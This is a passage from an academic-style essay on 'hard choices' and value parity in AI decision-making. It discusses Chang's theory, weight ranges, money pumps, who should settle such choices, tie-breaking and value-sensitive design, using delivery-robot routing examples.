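Chang leads a project to build the model with Nick Hawes, who directs the Oxford Robotics Institute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the project among those it funds. According to *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, the grants in this round were worth up to £200,000 each.

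*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year effort with simplified "toy" models. For recruitment, the team favours traditional rule-based software because people can program its criteria directly. When two candidates present a hard choice, the software flags them to the hiring committee, whose members say which values matter most. Their answer shapes both the appointment and the algorithm. The team is also building a prototype app based on a large language model. A user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and prompts the user to consider what they could commit to.

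The project does not appear to have published any results. ANU's *Artificial Intelligence and Value Alignment*, a notice for a lecture by Chang in August 2026, describes work on both the symbolic and the language-model versions as "already underway". The app's task is difficult, because the language models Hosseini and colleagues tested rarely detected when a person's known preferences left a question open. Wang thinks a language model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find hard, but he regards this as very different from deliberating about the options.

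Other designers have tried to make vehicles sensitive to conflicts of value. AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles from moral dilemmas to conflict sensitive design* (2025) describes a framework that ranks what stakeholders value and sets rules for when the vehicle should hand over control. Its example is a dog running into the road, where the car could hit the dog, swerve towards oncoming traffic or leave the road and risk hitting trees. Recognising such a conflict is useful, but most people may find the options easy to rank. A strict ranking of values also removes hard choices from the vehicle's decisions, so it can't help the vehicle recognise them.

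### Does parity need data on pairs?

Laitinen and Sahlgren object that parity would require data on pairs, because it is not transitive. They compare parity to love, since whether A loves B doesn't follow from facts about A and B taken separately. They also think rival theories that keep the relations between values transitive would be technologically much easier for robots.

The two routes are a counterexample to the claim about pairs. The original P is neither better nor worse than R, and R is neither better nor worse than P with faster lights, but P with faster lights is better than the original P. So "neither is better" is not transitive here, even though the program worked it out entirely from scores for single routes. Similarly, "within five centimetres of each other" is not transitive for people's heights, but anyone can check whether it holds by measuring each person once.

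A program with 1,000 routes needs two totals for each, or 2,000 numbers, while a table that recorded every pair separately would have 499,500 entries.

The rival theories have the same problem. If Raz is right that P and R are incomparable, then incomparability is not transitive either, as the same three routes show. If Broome is right that it is unsettled which of them is better, then being unsettled is not transitive. Any theory that leaves some pairs unranked has this problem unless the unranked pairs follow a special pattern. Chang, like her opponents, keeps "better" and "equally good" transitive.

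A mathematical result also supports this reply. If "better than" is transitive and nothing is better than itself, some set of complete rankings reproduces the whole pattern of comparisons, with A better than B exactly when every ranking puts A higher. Someone who thinks parity is a basic relation, and not the product of several permissible rankings, can therefore still store the pattern as a set of rankings.

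The result guarantees that the rankings exist, but not that a program can learn them. There may be a great many, and they may not correspond to weights on a few objectives. A program could then reproduce every judgment in its training data and still be unable to compare a new sculptor with a new composer. Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that it would have to learn what improves a sculptor, what improves a composer, and how large a difference between them makes one more creative than the other. This problem of getting from features to values would be serious even if parity were transitive.

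Even the forced choices between two options that developers already collect would help a machine recognise a hard choice. A diner might usually pick pie with cream over plain pie but pick sorbet half the time against either. No single set of rewards could match these choices, but two sets can if she uses each half the time, with the sorbet far below both pies in one set and far above them in the other.

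The same figures could come from two groups of diners who each find the choice easy but disagree with each other. If half of them love pie and half love sorbet, a program trained on their pooled answers may flag the choice as hard when nobody finds it hard. Developers need repeated answers from the same people to tell these cases apart, and even then they can't be sure that someone who switches finds the choice hard, because that person may be bored.

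### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

Once a program has flagged a choice, it may still have to act. Economists have studied how to do this since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom. He showed that, under certain conditions, an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a utility function u such that

if A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B).

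Economists now call this kind of function a Richter-Peleg representation. It gives option A a higher number than option B whenever A is better, but it may also do so when neither option is better. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) examines when such functions exist.

In the ensemble, the total at a weight of 0.5 is such a function. A program that always picks the highest total will never pick an option when a better one is available, so it is reasonable to act on a single score. But the score is a poor way to report how the options compare, because the gaps between totals don't show which choices are hard.

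That guarantee is Sen's standard, which economists call maximality. With more than two options, an option can meet this standard without ranking first at any weight. Suppose the robot could also take route M, a compromise that scores 6.8 for punctuality and 5.8 for clearance. Its total runs from 6.2 at a weight of 0.4 to 6.4 at 0.6. Neither P nor R beats M at every weight, so M is maximal. But M never ranks first, because at every weight either P or R scores at least 6.5.

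A stricter rule would keep only options that rank first under some permissible weight, which would exclude M. That seems a mistake if a person will choose from the list. M is never more than 0.6 behind the best route, while P and R can each be 0.8 behind. Someone who wants a route that isn't far behind the best under any permissible weight might choose M, but only if the program shows it.

### Trading in circles

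The best-known objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump. For example, a booking program holds a discounted ticket to Lisbon. An airline offers to exchange it for a ticket to Barcelona, and the program accepts because neither trip is better for the traveller. For the same reason, it then exchanges the Barcelona ticket for a full-fare ticket to Lisbon. The traveller has lost the discount and gained nothing. Anyone who understood the program could keep making slightly worse offers and collect the difference.

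Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that such preferences permit these exchanges without requiring them. A person can decline, but a program needs a rule, and if it tosses a coin over each exchange, it will make both one time in four.

One rule is to exchange a ticket only for something better. The program then keeps the discounted ticket, but whichever ticket it bought first has an advantage unrelated to its merits. A less restrictive rule is never to accept anything worse than an option the program has already given up. It could exchange Lisbon for Barcelona, but not go back to Lisbon at the full fare. Critics object that this makes a choice depend on offers that no longer exist, so two programs with the same preferences and the same tickets on offer might choose differently. For software acting on someone's behalf, this seems a minor drawback compared with a certain loss, provided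 the software keeps a record that its other copies can read.

Aumann's function offers another solution. If the program accepts an exchange only when it raises the total calculated with one fixed weight, no series of exchanges can bring it back to where it started, and it can still report that the choice was hard. But the same weight then settles every hard choice, so on the pavements the same people could always have to wait.

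A program that acts on a consistent rule can therefore avoid money pumps even if its preferences are incomplete. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) raises a different problem, which involves no exchanges. In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether each of two people becomes an artist or a banker, and neither life is better. In the shared scheme, both become artists on heads and both become bankers on tails, and artists get a small bonus. In the split scheme, the coin decides which person becomes an artist and which becomes a banker, and there is no bonus.

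Each person has an even chance of either career under both schemes, so the bonus makes the shared scheme better for both. But if we compare any result of the shared scheme with any result of the split scheme, one person always has a different career, and the bonus is too small to settle which result is better. If we concluded from this that neither scheme is better, we would contradict the earlier point that the shared scheme is better for both people.

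An ensemble avoids the contradiction if each model scores a scheme by its average result. The careers balance out however a model ranks artists against bankers, so the bonus gives the shared scheme the higher score. All the models therefore prefer the shared scheme, even though they disagree about the individual results. This means giving up the tempting conclusion, but no single model supported it, since each ranks all the results. A robot that compares two risky routes should likewise calculate each model's average score for each route before checking whether the models agree. If it instead checks for agreement on each pair of possible outcomes, it may flag a choice as hard even when every model clearly favours the same route.

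### Who sets the range?

Which choices count as hard in the example depends on the range of permissible weights, 0.4 to 0.6. If the range were only 0.49 to 0.51, P with faster lights would beat R at every weight, and the choice would no longer be flagged as hard. If it were 0 to 1, even the route past the school gate would count as a hard choice. An engineer who picks the range without consulting anyone is therefore deciding for other people which choices count as hard.

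Clear judgments restrict the range, so it doesn't have to be a guess. If people agree that P with more room is better than R, every permissible weight on punctuality must be above one third. If they agree that a faster version of the detour, scoring 7 and 8, is better than the original P, every weight must be below two thirds. A judgment that a choice is hard can require the range to be wider. If people find neither R nor P with faster lights better, and don't think they are equal, the range must include weights on both sides of about 0.49. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) gives a general mathematical version of this approach, in which an agent's trade-offs determine the whole set of admissible utility functions.

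Such judgments leave the ends of the range vague, but the program needs exact numbers. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6, the choice between P and R is hard if P's clearance score is 5.3 and easy if it is 5.4, a difference no pedestrian would notice. The program could make this cutoff less abrupt by reporting how much of the range favours each route. P with faster lights scores higher than R across about 56 per cent of the range. This figure assumes that every weight in the range counts equally, which is a further judgment someone has to make.

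Recognising a hard choice is even harder when several people have a say. Suppose one councillor accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.5 and another accepts weights from 0.5 to 0.6. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies groups whose members each have several utility functions. An earlier theorem shows that if the group must follow its members whenever they all prefer the same option, each of the group's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each member. The paper adds a matching condition and proves that, under certain assumptions, the group must also use every such combination.

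If the councillors count equally, their averaged weights run from 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose P's clearance score rises to 5. P now beats R at all these weights, so the choice is easy for the group. But R still wins at 0.4, a weight the first councillor accepts, so the choice is still hard for that councillor. Averaging can therefore remove the flag even though neither councillor has changed their mind. It makes sense if they are negotiating one policy. If they want to know whether a reasonable person could go either way, they should keep every weight that either of them accepts, which would preserve the flag here.

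### Checking the flags

A designer who has used people's judgments to set the range needs different judgments to test it. Wang doubts that most respondents have the concept of a hard choice, but they may not need it. Researchers could ask them to compare P with R, P with a version of P that has faster lights, and that version with R, allowing the answer "neither is better" each time. Someone who gives that answer to the first and last questions, but says that the faster lights improve P, has applied the small-improvement test.

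The results could still be misleading. Respondents who don't notice the change to the lights will appear to find the choice hard, so the second question has to confirm that they noticed it. Respondents who are unsure about the crowds may give the same answers as those who find the routes hard to compare, so researchers should give them full information and then repeat the questions. Forcing respondents to choose would be a poor substitute for this test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that a fully rational person who has to state a preference between options she cannot compare may appear to be reasoning badly.

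The proportion of choices that are hard also matters. Suppose a program makes 1,000 choices a day, of which 50 are hard. If it flags 45 of those but also a tenth of the easy ones, it will produce 140 flags, and only about a third of them will be correct. People who receive such flags may soon stop reading them carefully. A wider range would catch more of the hard choices but also produce more false alarms. The best range for a program that can wait for an answer may therefore be wrong for one that has to act within a second.

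## Who or what should settle a hard choice?

Wang sees three ways for a program to proceed once it has flagged a choice as hard. It can hand the choice to a person, pick an option at random, or settle the choice itself by revising its own objectives, which no existing machine can do in the way people can.

We can compare these answers by asking what would be lost if nobody deliberated. The loss is fairly clear for Sartre's student, who Wang thinks would remake himself by deliberating and deciding to fight, but not by tossing a coin. It is much less clear that anything comparable is at stake when a robot chooses between two streets.

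### Committing and drifting

Chang has the most developed account of what people do in hard choices. In *Hard Choices*, Chang separates given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, from will-based reasons, which the person creates. For someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy, the financial security of law and the intellectual excitement of philosophy are given reasons. If these reasons are on a par, she can commit to intellectual excitement. It was already a given reason to choose philosophy, and her commitment makes it a will-based reason too. That can make philosophy the career she has most reason to choose.

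Chang defends this power by appealing to freedom. If all reasons came from outside us, being rational would mean only discovering and following them. If they all came from the will, as some followers of Kant hold, nothing would stop a person from giving himself a reason to murder. On Chang's view, the will can add reasons only within limits that the given reasons set, so committing to the worse option in an easy choice cannot make it the better one. This explains why the power would be worth having, but it does not show that anyone has it. *An internalist approach to hard choices* (Wang, 2024) starts from the rival view that reasons rest on desires. On that view, the future philosopher settles her choice by coming to want one career more than the other, with no special act of will.

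People don't have to commit. Someone may become a lawyer because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, without putting herself behind either consideration. Chang calls this drifting, and regards it as no less rational than committing, because neither option is worse. People can also commit or drift in small choices, such as choosing a haircut or a toaster.

Goodman is more critical of drifting. He mentions the hero of Camus's *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt's observation about people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. But murder and collaboration were plainly the worse options, so these examples show the danger of not thinking about an easy choice. They don't show that drifting is wrong when neither option is worse.

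Goodman's main example is a team that has to choose a definition of fairness for an algorithm that recommends job candidates. He thinks several definitions are on a par, so the team must commit to one. He argues that only people can do this, because only they are moral agents, although an algorithm can then apply the definition they chose. He concludes that delegating such a choice to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". It would be odd to forbid something impossible, so he probably means that a machine cannot commit to a definition, and that it is wrong to let it produce an answer that people accept as though someone had committed.

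Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, accepts that it would be easy to write an algorithm that gives an answer in every hard choice, but thinks people who used it would give up the chance to shape their own lives. He also doesn't think people should simply keep the high-stakes decisions for themselves, since they already let software trade stocks, help decide on loans and drive cars.

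His argument is convincing for someone choosing between music and accountancy. It is harder to apply to a delivery robot, because its route is not part of anyone's life story, and the pedestrians who have to wait are not the people making the choice. Kozlovski extends the idea to companies and societies, which can also decide what they stand for. But a society has no single will, so it needs a procedure, such as a vote, to commit itself to anything.

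### Robots, designers and users

If a person should settle a hard choice, we still need to decide which person. Laitinen and Sahlgren approach this question through normative powers, the ability to create reasons or duties by an act such as promising or deciding with authority. Robots have no such powers. A robot may end up taking one street instead of another, but this gives nobody a new reason, because the robot has no will and no personal autonomy that others should respect.

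Designers have normative powers, but Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can use these powers on a robot's behalf. They compare the situation to a meeting, where only the chairperson can run the proceedings and nobody can make the members' joint decision in advance. Designers who program a robot to always prefer route P to route R do exercise power, but so does someone who designs a faulty voting machine. That person can change an election's result without having the right to cast anyone's vote.

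Users seem better placed to decide, since people already make promises and sign contracts by phone and computer. But the more independently a robot acts, the less its choices belong to its user. Settings the user picks beforehand may conflict in a situation the user didn't foresee. If the robot phones the user for instructions instead, the user decides, but the robot is no longer fully autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that when a machine affects other people, as a self-driving car does, perhaps those people should have a say too.

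The objection is right that designers cannot simply take over a choice that belongs to someone else, but it goes too far as a general claim about deciding in advance. People write wills, committees adopt standing orders, and a traveller can tell her booking software that architecture matters most to her this year. If it then books Barcelona, she has made the choice that mattered, even though she never saw the fares. But she cannot settle in advance how long strangers on a pavement should wait for a robot.

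### Can a standing policy be a commitment?

Chang argues that commitments are not plans or policies and do not bind the future. Someone who commits to a life with George can withdraw the next moment if she finds that she can no longer put herself behind his needs. If she has married him, she may owe him alimony, but that duty comes from a promise and not from the commitment. A delivery robot's settings are therefore not a commitment in Chang's sense, though the company might say that they express its commitment to keeping pavements clear.

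A robot's settings, by contrast, stay in force until somebody changes them, even if everyone who chose them has left the company. They could still carry out a commitment that people at the company continue to hold, much as a standing order at a bank carries out a decision to support a charity, but only if somebody knows what the policy is for and is willing to change it. Even a sincere commitment creates reasons only for whoever makes it, so a company's commitment to punctuality doesn't give a pedestrian any reason to step aside.

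Promises offer a better model. Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, explains that a promise creates a reason through an existing norm, that people should keep their promises, while a commitment needs no such norm. A city council's rules are like promises because residents' reasons to accept them come from existing norms about who may make rules for the pavements, and don't depend on the councillors' wills. Councils also routinely make rules in advance for cases that no councillor will ever see. A standing policy can therefore settle a hard choice about pavements, but it does so through authority, which the robot's designers usually lack.

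Laitinen and Sahlgren's objection about an improved R applies to councils too, since a council's commitment to P may create new hard cases, depending on how the commitment changes the comparison. In the earlier example, P scored 9 for punctuality and 4 for clearance, R scored 5 for punctuality and 8 for clearance, and the permissible weights on punctuality ranged from 0.4 to 0.6.

Suppose first that preferring P to R only narrows the range of weights. It rules out every weight below 0.5, because R has the higher total at those weights. If R's clearance score now rises to 8.4, R wins by 6.7 to 6.5 at a weight of 0.5, and P wins by 7.0 to about 6.4 at a weight of 0.6. The choice is hard, but it would have been hard without the commitment too. Narrowing the range cannot make an easy choice hard, because an option that wins at every weight in the wider range also wins at every weight in the narrower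 one.

If the commitment adds a point to P's total, it can turn an easy choice into a hard one. Without the extra point, a much better version of R that scores 6 and 10 beats P at every permissible weight. With it, P wins by 8.0 to 7.6 at a weight of 0.6 but still loses at 0.4. Chang's view can avoid this result because it lets will-based reasons matter only when the given reasons are on a par, and here they favour R. A programmer who gives the company's favourite route a fixed bonus could run into this problem.

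However, some new hard cases are unavoidable. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a person can make two promises when she cannot keep both and neither outweighs the other. A company that promises fast delivery to its customers and clear pavements to the city has put itself in this position.

### Treating both options as good enough

Laitinen and Sahlgren end with a simpler suggestion that they say deserves a closer look. A robot could perhaps treat both options in a hard choice as good enough, "flip a coin" and move on. The practical value of recognising hard choices would then be to stop the robot acting on tiny, meaningless differences in score.

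This conflicts with Chang, who holds that options being on a par never justifies tossing a coin. She is more willing to accept a coin toss in three other cases. The first is uncertainty, which she likens to choosing between two black boxes. The second is options that cannot be compared, which she places outside the scope of rational choice. The third is vague words, whose meaning people may tighten as they please. In these cases the chooser has no better way to decide, but when options are on a par, the chooser can commit to one of them.

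Chang's view that tossing a coin is irrational is hard to reconcile with her tolerance of drifting. If it is rational to become a lawyer because that is the easiest path, it is unclear why it is irrational to become one because a coin came up heads. The drifter hasn't committed to the law either. Chang could reply that someone who tosses a coin treats the careers as interchangeable, which they are not, while a drifter chooses one of them intentionally. But a machine can neither commit nor drift, so it loses nothing by tossing a coin.

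The words "good enough" raise a more serious difficulty. The fact that neither option is better doesn't make either acceptable. Two waiting places might be on a par because one forces wheelchair users into the road on their way up the street and the other does so on their way down. A robot that tosses coins therefore needs a separate minimum standard, and it should look for a third option if both fall below that standard.

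### What stakes and repetition change

Some serious choices can reasonably be left to chance. If two patients need the same liver and neither has the better claim, a lottery gives each of them a chance, and nobody has to invent a reason for turning one of them away. Chance has long had a place in decisions like this, about how to treat other people fairly. Tossing a coin seems wrong for Sartre's student partly because he is deciding what kind of life he will lead.

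A lottery can settle a hard choice only if people regard the claims as balanced. Most people in the experiment by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce favoured the patient without harmful habits, so a hospital that used a lottery in such a case would be overruling their preference.

High stakes also make it worse to mistake an easy choice for a hard one. If a robot tosses a coin between two streets when one was better, some people may lose a few seconds, but if a hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets a liver, a patient with the stronger claim may die. This is a reason to compare the options more carefully before using a lottery, but not to rule lotteries out.

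If a robot tosses a fair coin every working day to choose between Market Street, with its many short delays, and Mill Lane, with its two long ones, each group will wait on about half the days over a year. But in a month of 20 working days, there is about a one in four chance that the robot will take Mill Lane at least five days in a row. Alternating between the streets avoids such streaks, and people who know the pattern can plan around it.

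Repeated choices can therefore allow alternating between the options, which a single choice does not. A person can't seriously pursue careers in both law and philosophy by switching from day to day, but a fleet of robots can alternate between options.

### Machines that revise their own objectives

Wang defines resolving a hard choice as moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning anything new about the options. A machine can always select an option, for example by tossing a coin or by going back from several sets of weights to one. Neither method resolves the choice in Wang's sense, because the preference has to come from a process in which the agent changes.

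People settle hard choices by reconsidering their aims and reordering their priorities. The resolution problem is that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way. Wang admits that it is hard to prove that no such technology exists, and he discusses the closest candidates. Some systems can modify their reward models to a limited extent, to fit their environment or to learn from people, but they do so under a higher-level learning procedure that people designed for their own purposes. Upbringing and other causes also shape how people revise their aims, but Wang thinks these revisions do not usually serve anyone else's purposes.

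This difference may not matter as much as Wang suggests. A soldier trained to care about discipline may later decide for himself what discipline requires, even though the army had its own reasons for training him. A procedure that someone else designed might likewise leave room for real deliberation. What the machine can do within the procedure therefore matters, as well as who wrote it.

A cruder kind of preference change would be easy to build. Goodman cites a study that found that infants, like adults, change their preferences as a result of choosing, even without a well-developed idea of themselves. A robot could do something similar by slightly raising the weight on punctuality each time it happened to take the more punctual route. It would soon develop a preference without deliberating. This would be a bad design, because a coin toss in the first week could determine for years which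 pedestrians have to wait.

Wang gives several reasons against building machines that can truly resolve hard choices:

- A machine that can adjust its objectives may adjust them in ways that conflict with ours. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes, but it may be difficult to keep them limited.
- People may want to reserve some trade-offs between values for themselves, even if a machine could make them.
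- AI decisions are already hard to explain, and changing objectives would make them harder to trace.

But Wang also sees some reason to build such machines if neither a person nor a random pick is suitable. Too many choices may come up too fast for a person, and a random pick can weaken accountability because it breaks the link between an agent's internal state and its actions. So if an AI agent could ever be accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve the choice itself. Wang calls this a big "if", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all. He doesn't reach a verdict, but offers these gains and risks as a framework for assessing future systems.

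The argument from accountability seems weak even if one accepts its condition. A random pick might excuse the machine, but the company that decided to use one is still answerable for the odds, the options and the choice to leave the matter to chance. For serious choices that must be made quickly, a body with authority could also make a rule in advance. Such a rule wouldn't resolve each choice in Wang's sense, but it would avoid the dangers of machines that rewrite their own goals. The case for those machines then rests on situations that are too fast for a person, too serious for chance and too unusual for any rule. It would also be hardest in these situations to check how the machine had changed its goals.

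### Breaking ties

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, treat the ability to create a reason by an act of will as a hallmark of agency, and argue that present AI lacks it. They examine what happens when several neural networks vote on an answer and the vote is tied. For example, five networks might look at a photograph, with two voting for "dog", two for "cat" and one for "raccoon". Engineers can break such a tie in four ways:

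| Method | How it works in the example |
|---|---|
| Logic | Choose "dog" if dogs were more common in the training data |
| Mathematics | Compare the networks' average confidence, or find the most similar known photograph |
| Arbitrary rule | Choose the network or category with the lowest index number, which gives the same result every time |
| Randomness | Draw random numbers, which gives unpredictable results |

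Some early networks returned an error when there was a tie, which is a primitive way of handing the choice to someone else. Other researchers soon criticised this, and tie-breaking became a standard part of the design.

Swanepoel and Corks then imagine that a hiring program finds two candidates equally suitable. They reject arbitrary and random methods for a decision this important, and think logic and mathematics come closer to what people do. But they argue that a human manager, unlike any program, can decide what her reason for choosing will be. She might notice that one candidate belonged to a debating club and decide to hire that candidate for that reason.

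The example raises a problem for their view. If debating experience makes someone better at the job, it was a given reason from the start, and there was no tie. If it doesn't, the manager has rejected the other candidate for an irrelevant reason, and that candidate might reasonably have preferred a coin toss. This is less of a problem for Chang's theory, because on her account people commit to a feature that already counts in favour of an option.

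The cases also differ in structure from hard choices. The animal in the photograph is either a dog or a cat regardless of the networks' votes. The problem is that we don't know which, and the frequency of dogs in the training data is evidence. The reasons for choosing each of the two candidates are equally strong, so any small relevant difference would settle the matter. Neither more evidence nor a small difference settles a hard choice, so logical and mathematical tie-breakers that work well for photographs may give the false impression that they have found the better option.

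In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) sets a lower bar for agency, arguing that an AI system with control over its actions, among other capacities, could have free will in "a pragmatic and diagnostically useful sense". If so, a future robot might really choose its route, but that alone wouldn't give it authority over pedestrians. Most adults have free will in a much fuller sense without having the authority to make rules for a city's pavements.

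### How people judge machines and their makers

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports three experiments, with 626 participants, on whether people judge a machine's decision in a dilemma as they would judge the same decision by a person. The first used the trolley dilemma, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants rated an AI agent's behaviour as more immoral and more blameworthy than a human's, and what the agent did made no clear difference. The second used the footbridge dilemma, in which the agent can save the group only by pushing someone off a bridge. Participants judged pushing more harshly than doing nothing, and the type of agent did not affect their judgments. The third experiment produced a consistent pattern.

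So people don't distrust machines in every case. These ratings also don't measure who people think should settle hard choices. Many people think one option in each dilemma is clearly right, so the choice isn't hard for them, and a person can blame a machine for what it did while still wanting machines to make such decisions.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines (2022)* builds on earlier findings that people tend to judge machines by their results and humans by their intentions. In a randomised experiment, the researchers varied how able a machine seemed to plan and act, and how able it seemed to feel, and found that such perceptions can bring judgments of machines closer to judgments of humans. A company could therefore change how people judge a robot by describing it differently, without changing what it does.

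Asking a language model how the public would react does not avoid these biases. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models share people's tendency to blame driverless cars.

To learn whether people would accept a robot that tosses a coin or calls for help, researchers would need to keep the options and the outcome the same and vary only how the choice was made. They would also need to check that participants thought neither option was better, since a coin toss looks careless to anyone who thinks the choice was easy.

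People also judge those who program a machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) question the common assumption that AI should act as people would in the same situation. Their findings indicate that people may judge a human, an AI system in the same situation and the system's designers by different standards. People apply stricter moral constraints when the human role is visible. Chen and Xie ask which of these standards should guide the development of machines that make moral decisions, and whether the standards can be reconciled.

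If this holds for delivery robots, the public may be stricter about a written rule that sends them down Mill Lane than about a robot that goes there for no apparent reason. Companies would then have an incentive to hide their rules. But a city council can examine and change a written rule, and it can't do this when nobody admits that a choice was made.

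## What would value-sensitive design have to do differently?

Value-sensitive design is the best-known method for producing a written rule for delivery robots. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it so that designers would consider human values from the start instead of waiting for complaints. *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, dates it to the 1990s. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Design for values* (2024), places it in a wider family of approaches that includes privacy-by-design and ethics-by-design.

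Designers who use the method move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, they work out who is affected and what the values at stake mean. In the empirical part, they interview people, run surveys and test prototypes. In the technical part, they examine which features of the product help or hinder each value. For a delivery robot, the conceptual question might be whether access to a pavement means having room to pass or being able to manage without a stranger's help. In the empirical part, designers could follow wheelchair users along the route, and in the technical part they could test whether the robot's sensors recognise a kerb ramp under snow.

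Friedman and her colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a product or interact with it, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected in other ways. Pedestrians fit awkwardly into this scheme because they have to walk round a delivery robot without being its customers. The distinction is useful mainly because it stops designers from consulting only customers.

Van de Poel also warns that what people call important in interviews may not be valuable. For example, some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or age, but that doesn't make discrimination valuable. Designers therefore have to ask whether there is good reason to pursue a value, as well as whether anyone holds it.

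### From a value to a requirement

"Access" is too general to program. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), Van de Poel set out the values hierarchy, a tool for making values specific. It has three levels: values at the top, then norms that describe what respecting a value means in a given setting, then design requirements that engineers can build and test.

| Level | Pedestrians' access |
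|---|---|
| Value | Everyone can use the pavement |
| Norm | A robot must never keep anyone in the road |
| Requirement | At a crossing, the robot waits at least 1.5 metres behind the kerb ramp |

Designers can also work upwards by asking what a requirement is for. Suppose a company requires its robots to wait 1.5 metres behind the ramp, to meet the norm that people must be able to get out of the road. At a corner where a wheelchair needs two metres to turn, a robot that met the requirement would still break the norm.

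IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European farming-technology project, stresses that norms can't be deduced from values, or design requirements from norms. There may be several good ways to translate each into the next. Access, for example, supports a norm of keeping pedestrians' total delay low, but also a norm that no group of pedestrians should regularly wait longer than others. The second norm might require a delivery robot to alternate between streets, which the first would rule out if one street always causes less delay. So a hard choice can arise within a single value, even before designers consider others such as punctuality or privacy.

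The hierarchy can help people find out what they disagree about. Delft Design for Values (2018) reports a lecture in which van de Poel suggested using it to map stakeholders' opinions. Two residents who argue about the 1.5 metres may both accept the norm and differ only about how much room a wheelchair needs, which they can measure. Measuring won't resolve a disagreement about whether access matters more than quick delivery.

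### Ways of handling a conflict

Van de Poel describes four types of strategy for conflicts between values. Designers can look for the best overall option, accept any option that is good enough on each value, reinterpret the values, or invent something that avoids the conflict. Only the first type requires making the values commensurable in some way.

Cost-benefit analysis is the most demanding of these, because it expresses everything in money. Suppose the direct route P brings lunch four minutes sooner than the detour R but delays pedestrians by three minutes in total. If a minute is worth 10p to the customer, P's benefit is 40p. Pedestrians might be willing to pay 12p to avoid a minute's delay but want 15p as compensation for one, and surveys often find a gap of this kind. At 12p a minute, the delay costs pedestrians 36p and P is the better route. At 15p, it costs them 45p and R is better.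 Facts about the street don't determine whether the analyst should ask what pedestrians would pay to avoid the delay or what they would accept as compensation for it.

Designers can trade the values off directly instead of converting them to money, for instance by deciding how many seconds of punctuality make up for a lost metre of clearance. They still need an exchange rate, and it can change, since the first metre of clearance matters far more than the fifth. A less demanding rule is to choose the option whose weakest score is highest. P scores 9 for punctuality and 4 for clearance, and R scores 5 and 8, so this rule selects R. The rule needs no exchange rate, but it still compares levels across the two values, because it assumes that a 4 for clearance is worse than a 5 for punctuality. Oddly, it also selects R over a version that scores 4.9 for punctuality and 10 for clearance, giving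 up two points of clearance to save a tenth of a point of punctuality.

What if designers can only rank the options on each value, with no comparison between values at all? Suppose they have three designs, A, B and C. The order is A, B, C for punctuality, B, C, A for access and C, A, B for privacy. If they go by the majority of values, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so there is no best design. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Arrow proved it for voters, but it applies equally to values. With at least three options and two values, no procedure can turn every possible set of rankings into an overall ranking while meeting three mild conditions:

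- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the values rank those two.
- No single value always gets its way.

Arrow also assumed that the overall ranking is complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or tied. If designers drop that assumption, they can meet all three conditions by calling one option better only when every value ranks it higher. But that rule leaves far too many options unranked, as the Pareto filter did with the route past the school gate. To rank more of them, designers need to compare the values with each other, even if only roughly, such as by setting a range of permissible weights.

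Designers can set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all, a strategy van de Poel calls satisficing. This doesn't require a common measure for the values. If the minimum is 4 on both scores, P and R both pass and the designers still have to choose. If it is 5, only R passes, and if it is 6, neither does. Whoever sets the minimum may therefore settle the hard choice without mentioning it. This is less worrying when the minimum has independent support, for example from an accessibility law, because then nobody chose it to favour a particular route.

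Reinterpreting a value, which van de Poel calls respecification, can sometimes remove a conflict. He distinguishes three conceptions of informational privacy: keeping information secret, giving people control over it, and letting it flow only where the norms of the setting allow. For example, patients usually think it appropriate for their doctor, but not their employer, to have their medical data. A delivery company that understands privacy as secrecy should delete its street video as soon as possible, even if using the video to improve its maps would make the robots safer. If it understands privacy as respect for the norms of the setting, it may be able to keep the video for mapping, provided nobody uses it for advertising. Giving people control is hard on a pavement, because passers-by can't sensibly consent one at a time.

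Designers may choose whichever conception of a value suits the product. Van de Poel requires the new conception to be adequate to the underlying value, which rules out the worst abuses. But if two conceptions are adequate and neither is better, choosing between them is a hard choice too. Reinterpreting the value then only moves the conflict up the hierarchy, where fewer people are likely to notice it.

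Designers can also look for a new option. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. Environmentalists and fishermen objected because closing it would have destroyed a tidal habitat. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would close only when a flood threatened. It was a great improvement on the earlier alternatives, though a permanent dam would have been somewhat safer and an open estuary somewhat better for wildlife. Similarly, a city could turn a parking space near a cramped corner into a waiting bay for delivery robots. That would clear the ramp, but the driver who used to park there would lose the space, so some conflict may remain.

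### Moral overload

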